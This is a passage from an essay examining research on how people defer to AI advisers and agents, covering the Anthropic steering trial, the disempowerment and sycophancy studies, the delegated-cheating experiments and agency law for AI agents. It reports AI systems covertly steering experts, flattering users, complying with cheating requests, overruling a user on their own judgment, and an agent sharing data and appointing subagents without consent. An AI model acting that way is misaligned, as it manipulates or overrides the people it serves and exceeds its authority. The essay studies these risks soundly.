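and the review helps only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*. With *c* at one half and *f* at one tenth, she improves any AI that is right less than 83 percent of the time. She would raise one that is right 60 percent of the time to 74 percent. To improve the one that is right 90 percent of the time, she would have to spoil fewer than one in 18 of its correct answers. As AI gets better, it leaves fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil, so a reviewer whose skills stay the same will eventually start to do harm.

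When Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot, they rejected 20 percent of its wrong answers and 7 percent of its right ones. People who reject answers at these rates would improve on an AI's accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 73 percent of the time, even if they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the correct one.

This is a good argument for deferring on factual questions, but it has limits. It counts every mistake equally, while a reviewer who lowers the total score may still be worth having if she catches the dangerous errors. It also leaves out legal duties to review a decision and the effect on her own skills if she stops checking. Finally, *p* has to be the AI's accuracy on the kind of question being asked. The model in the film experiments may have been reliable on many subjects, but that didn't help someone asking about the turtle.

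### The Anthropic trial

The reviewer's score is meaningful only if each answer is either right or wrong. Much professional work involves choosing among several defensible answers. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts still make those choices while an AI agent writes the code and does the calculations.

*Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of that assumption. In the trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms. Its board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but did not define productivity. Each analyst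 had to make four analytical choices and then a recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms' levels, adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Only farms in the programme | The whole membership |
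| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

For each decision and each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the researchers put this in a hidden prompt. According to the German site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the prompt also told the agent to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

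On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen if the agent favoured it than if it favoured the alternative. If the analysts would otherwise have been evenly split, this equals a default bonus of about 1.8, nearly the same as for the chatbot that Salvi and colleagues told to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

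The agent had a smaller effect on the recommendation itself, 17 points, and the result was statistically uncertain (*p* = 0.069). Its influence may have come mostly through the earlier choices that shaped the estimate. In an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned in advance, the agent's four assigned preferences predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The preferences probably predicted so many recommendations because the choices had large effects relative to the board's threshold. Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), and the threshold was only 3 to 4 percent. An analyst could therefore reach her own conclusion from an estimate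 that the agent had largely determined.

### Persuaded, or just going along

The analysts may have followed the agent's suggestions because they didn't mind which option they took. If two options are equally defensible, an analyst loses little by taking the one the agent suggests. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 percent of the decisions, and that in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

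Indifference explains only part of this. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60 percent switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. This figure probably rests on a minority of the decisions, because the agent often spoke first, but it suggests that the agent's arguments persuaded people who already had a view. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to know which analysts were persuaded and which went along.

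The analysts' own accounts reveal little of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. This omission is not necessarily dishonest, because a person who finds an argument convincing can adopt it as her own reason, and she can explain why one option is better without saying where the argument came from. But a manager who reads the justification can't tell how much of the judgment was the analyst's.

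新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind calling the result classic subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the analysts could read every argument and the arguments were honest. But they could not see that a coin flip had chosen the side, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other one.

People can give similar approval to AI advisers that serve their interests and ones that don't. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on purchases and 20 on personal problems. At least three-quarters of the participants still called those advisers helpful.

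### Experts and their blind spots

In the Anthropic trial, neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably predicted who would resist the agent, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found more benefit from expertise. In it, 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced.

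Both results could be right. Expertise helps people spot invalid work, but all the options in the Anthropic trial were valid. An expert who checked the agent's proposal to measure yield per hectare would find nothing wrong with it, and might never ask whether the board cared more about costs. Even on questions with right answers, skill does not fully protect people from error. Requarth, writing in The Transmitter, mentions a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

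The trial also contains some evidence in favour of the agent. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent, and that their median time was 90 minutes rather than 65. The comparison is weak, because those 11 people chose not to use AI and may have differed from the others, and 55 percent of 11 is only six analyses. Still, the gap is large. The agent may plausibly have prevented many mistakes while also making most of the judgment calls. If so, an organisation that looked only at error rates would not notice how much control had passed to the agent.

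The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. The researchers told the agent to take a side, which probably made it more one-sided than an ordinary assistant. They used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. An agronomist working on her own region's farms might well challenge the agent more often. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

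### Why accuracy cannot settle a judgment call

The calculation that favoured leaving the AI alone needs a value for *p*, but there is none for the choice between yield per hectare and yield relative to cost. The better measure depends on what the board is trying to achieve, and the board hadn't said. One could define *p* as the chance that the agent picks the measure the board would want on reflection, but its record on factual questions is weak evidence of that chance. The analyst might do better to ask the board. Many personal and moral choices have the same structure.

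If both options are defensible, a single analyst may lose nothing by letting the agent choose once, as a defender of deference could argue. But the choice still affects whether farms keep their advisory service, and whoever shapes the agent's preferences gains influence over that choice without having to persuade the board.

The reply is weaker still when many analysts use the same model. Herdagdelen and colleagues also ran the agent with no assigned preference, and it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If analysts working alone were evenly split on each of the four analytical choices, two of them would make the same four choices about one time in 16. If both instead followed the same agent on each choice 86 percent of the time, they would match about one time in three. This assumes that the choices are independent and that an ordinary agent is as influential as the one in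 the trial, so the true figure could be lower. But a board that commissioned a second analysis as a check might read the agreement as confirmation, when both analyses reflected the same model's tendencies. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety reviews.

Other evidence suggests agents are less uniform than this. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human research teams had already studied. Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

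Alizadeh and colleagues counted every model an agent ran, including robustness checks, whereas the trial recorded only the option that an analyst finally used. In their main analyses, Alizadeh and colleagues' agents also tended to repeat certain choices. Claude Code's main analysis put the number of immigrants in a country and the rate of new arrivals into the same model, which none of the 20 human teams in the comparison did. Both agents also varied their choice of countries less than people did. An agent may try many models and still settle on the same main analysis, which is the one most likely to reach a board.

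Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. An analyst can already request both. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) recommends standing instructions that make the agent point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. That would address the one-sidedness, though analysts who never asked about alternatives may not read them either. An easier safeguard is for the analyst to write down which option she prefers, and why, before she opens the agent, so that she can tell afterward whether she changed her mind.

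## Leaving personal and moral decisions to an AI assistant

When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner, the answer depends largely on what she cares about. She has nobody else to ask what that is, whereas an analyst who doesn't know what a board means by productivity can ask the board. The chatbot might mislead her about her partner, talk her out of her own priorities, or write a message she sends and later regrets.

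### Situational disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for these three risks in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not match those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It could pressure her into putting economic needs first when she otherwise wouldn't. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest but, short of time, submit an AI-drafted comment that misstates her position.

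The definition concerns what happens to a person in a given situation, and leaves out her skills and her wider power. On this view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing important if she has GPS. Deference counts as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that aren't true to the person's values. An assistant that made all of a user's decisions exactly as her values required would therefore not disempower her. Relational theorists such as Marina Oshana would disagree, because the user would no longer have power over her own choices.

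Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but actual disempowerment depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest.

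They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, using a tool that keeps researchers from reading individual chats. One Claude model removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model rated the rest on each axis as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

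| Axis | A severe case | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across her life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

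Severe cases were rare on every axis, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle (about 9.5 percent in Anthropic's chart) had moderate or severe potential on at least one axis, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. The paper's counts imply a rate of at most 1.9 percent across all subjects.

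In one common pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, specifying the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending, and users came back for the next instruction. In another, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users usually asked for these scripts and verdicts and seldom pushed back. Some who sent Claude's messages soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". That sounds like the alienation John Christman treats as a sign that a desire is not one's own, even though these users had chosen to rely on Claude. Most people who acted on false beliefs expressed no regret, presumably because they still believed them.

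The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. A shift toward personal subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models were probably not the only cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. If better models make fewer basic mistakes for users to complain about, personal conversations will make up more of the rated sample even if ordinary use stays the same.

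### What transcripts cannot show

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a transcript doesn't show what happens after the user stops typing. If a user sends someone a message and regrets it but never tells Claude, the researchers cannot count that case. Their conclusion would follow if the classifier raised few false alarms, but the count is small enough for even a low error rate to matter. The classifier found signs of actual harm to users' actions in about 270 conversations. Misreading one in 50 of the 13,172 conversations already flagged on that axis would produce about as many false alarms.

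The researchers checked the classifier against human ratings, and more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test because there are only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that humans had not rated severe.

The descriptions of typical conversations need more caution than the rates. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool's summaries of groups of conversations sometimes "assume the worst", and may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". It advises researchers to use classifiers to measure how common something is, as Sharma and colleagues did for the rates in the table. But they used the summaries to rank the ways Claude distorted beliefs, so their finding that flattering agreement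 was the most common way is less certain.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what AI companies report about their users. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with the tool. According to Anthropic (2026), a Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations, but that in nearly three-quarters they set the direction and Claude assisted. This suggests that people can hand over important work while staying in charge of it. The evidence is only partly independent, because the Stanford team saw totals and summaries that Claude itself had produced.

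### Why people keep using chatbots that fail them

Interviews can fill in some of what transcripts leave out. Angela, one of the daily users whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed, was working several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. A classifier might well have flagged her conversations because she relied on the chatbot for so many personal decisions, but she saw them as a turning point. A transcript could not establish whether leaving her partner was right for her. Her account has limits too, because it cannot establish whether the chatbot judged him fairly.

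The study, published in July 2026, argues that people decide how to use AI largely by how much more capable it makes them feel. Participants felt more capable of getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, handling relationships and dealing with institutions. They weighed these gains against the chatbot's errors. Sal, a medical student, kept using a chatbot after it gave him an invented figure in some investing advice. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Teddy, a salesman, accepted the risk of a wrong answer when an error seemed unlikely and would have only minor consequences for him.

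This is good evidence against the idea that people keep using chatbots only because they think chatbots are reliable. It is also evidence against treating heavy users as passive, since many could explain what they gained and what worried them. But it doesn't rebut the findings on disempowerment. Someone can feel more capable while acting on a false belief, and people can weigh only the errors they notice. Sal found the invented figure only after a long exchange. The participants were also all committed users, so they didn't include anyone who had tried a chatbot, felt no more capable and given up.

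Confidence seemed to matter too, as participants who doubted their own judgment deferred more. Lila got stuck revising work emails over and over because she believed ChatGPT always wrote better than she could. Teddy simply switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck.

### How training can reward sycophancy

Anthropic looked for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance from Claude. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

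Training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers often show people two responses, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a preference model, which predicts what people will like. In a common version, the model gives each response a score *r*, then predicts people's choices by putting the scores into the logit formula used for defaults, without the bonus.

The developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. If this training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of response A relative to response B by *e*^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/*β*), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the responses' scores and *β* sets how strongly the training keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour.

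Suppose a user asks whether her partner is manipulative. Response A agrees that he is, and response B asks what happened. If people prefer A 60 percent of the time, A scores about 0.41 higher than B. After training with *β* at 0.1, an assistant that used to give the two responses equally often will give A about 98 percent of the time. The numbers are illustrative, but training can turn people's mild preference for agreement into an assistant that almost always agrees.

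People also rate responses before anyone has acted on the advice. Sharma and colleagues found that rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted or made judgments contrary to their values. Collecting ratings later might therefore help with bad advice that people come to regret, but it would help less with false beliefs, because users who adopted them still rated their conversations highly.

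It is less clear that this kind of training caused the patterns in Claude. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the responses it rated highest. These were about as disempowering as the average response, so the preference model did not strongly reward disempowering responses or filter them out. Modern training also uses much besides human ratings, including written principles for how the assistant should behave.

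Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reports that after it changed its training data, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. But in its summary of the disempowerment study, Anthropic writes that such reductions are necessary but not sufficient, because users also hand over decisions voluntarily. An assistant that was never sycophantic could still tell a user to leave her partner without asking what she wants from the relationship.

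### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants on six behaviours that support a user's agency. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour, and a second model scored the responses, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The averages below cover 25 assistants.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
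|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd priority, such as palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph containing one falsehood | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and says she will act on it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
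| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information the assistant needs | 24.2% |

In a test of whether AI assistants leave life decisions to the user, the assistants typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent on this test, and xAI's averaged 17.8 percent. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for respecting users' unusual priorities, at 25.1 percent.

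Part of the reason is that models score well on some of the tests by doing what the user asks and on others by resisting it. xAI's models did well on the four tests that are mostly compatible with following instructions and worst on the two that most require pushing back. A single total score hides this difference, and Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the scores as a ranking or a target.

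Newer models were not consistently better. The latest ones asked far more clarifying questions than most older ones, but scores on social boundaries fell from around 90 percent for several Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 percent for the Claude 4 models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the ones people use now. The scores also come from single exchanges, which cannot capture dependence that builds up over months.

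People disagree about which responses support agency. The researchers asked 468 people to score some of the responses, then measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. A typical person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while the scoring model's agreement with the human average was 0.58. The benchmark also rests on the assumption that an assistant should not make an important decision for a user in a single exchange. Someone who has thought about the decision for months and wants a clear second opinion could reasonably find that unhelpful.

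### Moral deference

That assumption relates to an older dispute in philosophy. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to report a colleague who is padding his expenses. It answers yes, and she reports him without knowing why that is right. Philosophers call this moral deference, and they disagree about whether anything is wrong with it if the adviser is reliable.

Alison Hills thinks people usually miss something when they rely on someone else's moral judgement. In her example, Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a trustworthy friend, who says it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding. That includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to work out what follows in a similar case. If someone offers her leather shoes,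 she may have to ask her friend again. Hills also holds that an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, whereas Eleanor's reason is that her friend said so.

Paulina Sliwa defends moral testimony by noting that people facing a hard choice often ask a friend with better judgment, perhaps because they suspect themselves of bias, and that this can be a sign of good character. She argues that an action can have moral worth if the person wants to do right and knows what that is, and that a friend can supply the knowledge. David Enoch also defends moral testimony, arguing that if someone knows that another person judges such cases better than she does, insisting on her own judgment exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged.

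Enoch's argument is powerful when a mistake would harm other people. It would be self-indulgent to wrong a colleague for one's own moral development. Hills can reply that people may still seek advice, provided they think it through for themselves. An AI assistant can help with this by explaining its reasons at any length. When there is no time to think, someone could follow the advice first and work out the reasons afterwards.

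The harder problem is knowing whether an AI adviser is reliable. Sarah McGrath has pointed out that people can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but have no similarly independent way to check a moral adviser. A user who judges an assistant by whether its verdicts seem right to her will rate a sycophantic one highly, so her rating is not good enough evidence of reliability for Enoch's argument.

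The case for deferring to an assistant is even weaker when the question is what the user herself values. An assistant may know more than she does about divorce law or the signs of abuse, but if she is deciding how much loneliness she would accept in exchange for independence, the assistant can help only by finding out what matters to her.

### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating an action can also lead people to ask for things they would not do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants one to six cents for each of ten private die rolls, depending on the number reported, so participants could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine.

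When people reported die rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. That share fell to about 75 percent when they had to write explicit rules telling the machine what to report for each roll, to about half when they chose example data to train it, and to about 15 percent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The researchers attribute the drop to vague instructions, which let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

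The 15 percent figure probably overstates the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a random choice would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead. The stakes were small, at no more than 60 cents for all ten rolls.

In another experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. However, the human agents were more likely to refuse. About half of them refused to cheat fully, although they were paid to follow instructions. According to a working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent of such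 requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 percent.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The researchers also tried adding warnings. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well than a sentence at the end of the user's instructions forbidding the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances, but even that usually didn't eliminate cheating. Someone also has to foresee the particular kind of dishonesty to write such a rule, and a user who hopes to profit from the lie has little reason to write one.

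## Consent and authority when an AI agent acts for someone

The participants who delegated their die rolls gave the machine one narrow job. An AI agent that books a trip may take dozens of actions for its user, including spending her money, accepting contracts in her name and sharing her personal data. She asked for the trip, but she may not have agreed to everything the agent did to arrange it. The law can also hold people to things they never really agreed to, so whether she consented is a separate question from whether she is legally bound.

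### The conditions of consent

Consent makes acceptable an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. In the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's example, it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". It has this effect only if it is informed, voluntary, specific and open to withdrawal. A patient who knows the risks of a knee operation and is free to refuse can consent to it. Her consent does not cover a hip operation, and she can withdraw it before the anaesthetic.

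These conditions become hard to meet when companies ask people to agree to too much. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor estimated how long an American would need to read the privacy policy of every website she visited in a year. The median policy on 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, or about ten minutes' reading, and they put the number of sites at 1,462. That gives

1,462 × 10 / 60 ≈ 244 hours,

or about six weeks of full-time work. Their low and high estimates were 181 and 304 hours. Policies have grown since. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, cites an analysis of the 20 most-used apps of 2018, whose policies averaged 3,964 words. Reading 1,462 policies of that length would take about 386 hours.

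Even then, she would not be well informed. She can't tell from a promise of "reasonable" security which contractors will handle her data, and she can't foresee what an algorithm will infer by combining it with other people's. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and still calls such decisions "a wild guess".

The other conditions are almost as hard to meet. Her consent is barely voluntary if refusing means going without a service that her employer or all her friends use. Making consent specific means asking for it more often, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a separate opt-in for each purpose. People then click "accept" just to get rid of the box, a reaction known as consent fatigue. She can usually withdraw her consent later, but she has to remember whom she gave it to.

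An AI agent could help by reading all 1,462 policies and pointing out the unusual terms. Solove doubts that software can make privacy decisions for people, because those decisions depend so much on context, and notes that earlier attempts such as the Do Not Track browser setting failed. Those tools sent a fixed preference, whereas a language model can take much more context into account. But an agent can't report what a company has left out of its policy. If the agent also accepts the terms, its user may not know that there were any.

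### Consent as a fiction

US law often infers consent from a person's failure to opt out, while the GDPR requires a positive act, such as ticking a box. Solove thinks both approaches produce mostly fictional consent, and that the European one can do more harm because a company with a record of a million clicks on "accept" may feel entitled to do more with the data than one that merely posted a notice. But Solove opposes having the government decide which uses of data to allow, because people should have some freedom to make their own choices, including bad ones.

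The proposed compromise, "murky consent", would give a company only a weak and limited licence to use someone's data. The company would have to seek consent in a way that suits the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own, and avoid unreasonable risks to them or to society. If it broke these duties, the consent could be invalid even if the person had clicked "accept".

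This shifts attention from whether she agreed to the deal to whether it was good for her. That is an improvement when she could not have understood the deal, but someone else then has to judge what is good for her, which brings back some of the government control Solove wants to avoid. The duties would probably work best against practices that almost nobody would knowingly accept, and would give less guidance where reasonable people differ, such as on whether to trade location data for a discount.

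### Agreement without autonomy

A user can also have the relevant facts and agree clearly without the decision being her own. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Situating Vulnerability* about chatbots that present themselves as caring companions. Such a chatbot can sway her without her noticing by warmly presenting one option as the caring one, which resembles the hidden influence some philosophers call manipulation. Or it can gradually take over her decisions, until she no longer forms her own reasons or consults people who might disagree.

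Someone under a partner's control may state her decision firmly, and a user who has handed over her judgment may be satisfied, so both can appear to consent. Xu and colleagues conclude that this "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy, and that disclosure alone cannot solve the problem. They would examine how the person reached the decision, including whether she had real alternatives, acted on her own reasons, and could have disagreed.

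The conclusion is slightly too strong. A "yes" is evidence of autonomy if people who are deciding freely are more likely to give it than people who are not. In the cases Xu and colleagues describe, pressure or dependence makes both groups equally likely to agree, so a yes is not evidence of autonomy. But for an ordinary flight booking, a clear and informed yes is usually enough.

An assistant that infers what a user wants beyond what she says can also overrule her. Yang collected 118 public reports of AI behaviour. In one, an assistant refused to write another image prompt. The user had already announced several "final" attempts, and the assistant decided that the new request was procrastination. Yang judges such interventions by whether the user authorised them. If a user has told her assistant to stop her shopping after midnight, it serves her by objecting. Without such an instruction,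 it could raise a concern once and then do what she asks.

### What agency law requires

Courts have long dealt with people who act for others under incomplete instructions. Agency law covers relationships in which an agent, such as a lawyer or company director, acts for a principal and under the principal's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this law to AI, drawing on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law. Other countries' rules differ in detail.

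An agent has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said and done. This includes steps that are necessary or incidental to the task. She has to interpret her instructions reasonably and sometimes ask the principal to clarify them.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. Suppose a shop owner introduces someone to a supplier as her buyer, but privately tells him to spend no more than $1,000. If he orders $1,500 of stock, the supplier can probably hold her to the order. The supplier must reasonably believe that the buyer has authority, and that belief must come from something the owner said or did, so the buyer can't create apparent authority just by claiming it.

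A principal can ratify an unauthorised deal, meaning approve it afterwards, by saying so or by knowingly keeping the benefits. The deal then binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. She generally has to know the important facts, and she can't accept only the good parts of the deal.

Agents also owe the principal loyalty. They may not secretly profit from her transactions, help the other side, compete with her, or use her confidential information for anyone else's benefit. They must tell her facts she would want to know. She can revoke their authority, though outsiders who have not heard about the revocation may still be able to rely on the agents' apparent authority.

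### Where software fits and where it doesn't

Kolt finds that the same problems arise with AI agents. In one example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. She has not said which products or sales tactics are acceptable, so the agent has to use discretion. A duty of loyalty saves her from writing instructions against every possible abuse.

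But software is not legally an agent. Under the *Restatement*, an agent has to be a person, an organisation or other entity that can hold rights and obligations. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott compared software agents to a typewriter or a fax machine. In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows programs to form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. A user can therefore be worse off with software than with a human agent. If a human agent exceeded his instructions, the seller would have to show apparent authority to hold her to the purchase, but if her software did so, the seller may be able to treat the purchase as her own.

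According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Anat Lior has called for the law to recognise computer programs as agents, but has raised the problem of identifying the principal. The user gives the instructions, but the developer largely determines how the software interprets them.

The usual ways of controlling human agents also work poorly on AI agents. A human agent wants to be paid and fears losing her licence or reputation. Software has no such motives by default, and giving it some could backfire, since a program designed to earn money for itself would have a conflict of interest with its user. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which rewards and penalties would not fix. Monitoring is hard when an agent acts faster than anyone can read. Other AI systems could monitor it, but they can fail in similar ways.

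These objections apply to the software, but the companies that build and run it do respond to money and reputation. A human travel agent who took a secret commission from an airline would breach her duty of loyalty. If a company's software steers users to an airline that pays the company, the users suffer the same harm, and the law could place that duty on the company. Kolt discusses a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. That could help with hidden commissions, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, so someone would still have to check the payments.

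### One booking, step by step

Suppose Nadia tells an AI agent to book flights to Lisbon for herself and her sister for no more than $1,000 in total. The agent can use her email, her card and her saved documents. It opens an account on a travel site, accepts the terms and sends both women's passport details. It also ticks a box to share their data with the site's partners in return for $20 off. It then buys two non-refundable tickets for $940. Refundable tickets would have cost $1,150.

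| Step | Did anyone consent? | Who is probably bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the instruction | Nadia agreed to a purchase within her budget. | Nobody yet. She can still revoke the instruction. |
| Accepting the site's terms | Nadia could expect some terms but never saw these. | Nadia, at least by ordinary terms, because accepting them is incidental to booking. |
| Sending passport details | Nadia did by implication, if the airline needs them. Her sister did only if she agreed to let Nadia use hers. | The site must follow data protection law whoever sent the details. |
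| Sharing data with partners | Neither sister did. The booking did not require it. | The site would struggle to show specific, informed consent under the GDPR. |
| Buying the tickets | Nadia agreed to the price but not clearly to giving up refunds. | Nadia, to the airline. |

Courts could decide some of these points differently, depending on the country and the wording of the terms. But the table shows that a single click by the agent can bind Nadia to a contract without being valid consent to a use of her data. The click also involves her sister, who never gave the agent any instructions, and Nadia's authorisation does not give it the right to consent on her sister's behalf.

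The agent's choice of tickets is defensible, because the budget ruled out refundable ones. But Nadia might have raised the budget if she had known. A good human agent would probably have asked, since the question takes seconds and a wrong guess could cost $940.

If the agent had spent $1,150 instead, it would have broken her instructions, but she might still have had to pay, because she gave it her card and her email account and the airline couldn't have known about her limit. A private instruction protects her only if something enforces it, such as a payment card that declines anything above $1,000.

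The next morning, Nadia opens the confirmation email and chooses seats. If the email stated the price and the refund rule, her choice of seats probably counts as ratification. If she saw only the agent's message that Lisbon was booked, she has a better argument that she did not know what she was accepting. The quality of the agent's reports can therefore affect her legal position.

Revoking the agent's authority would stop future purchases, but it would not undo this one or retrieve the data. It also might not stop any other program to which the agent had passed part of the job. Kolt notes that a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if she reasonably believes the principal agrees, or in an emergency when she cannot reach the principal. Nadia may not know that a second program exists or that it has her passport number.

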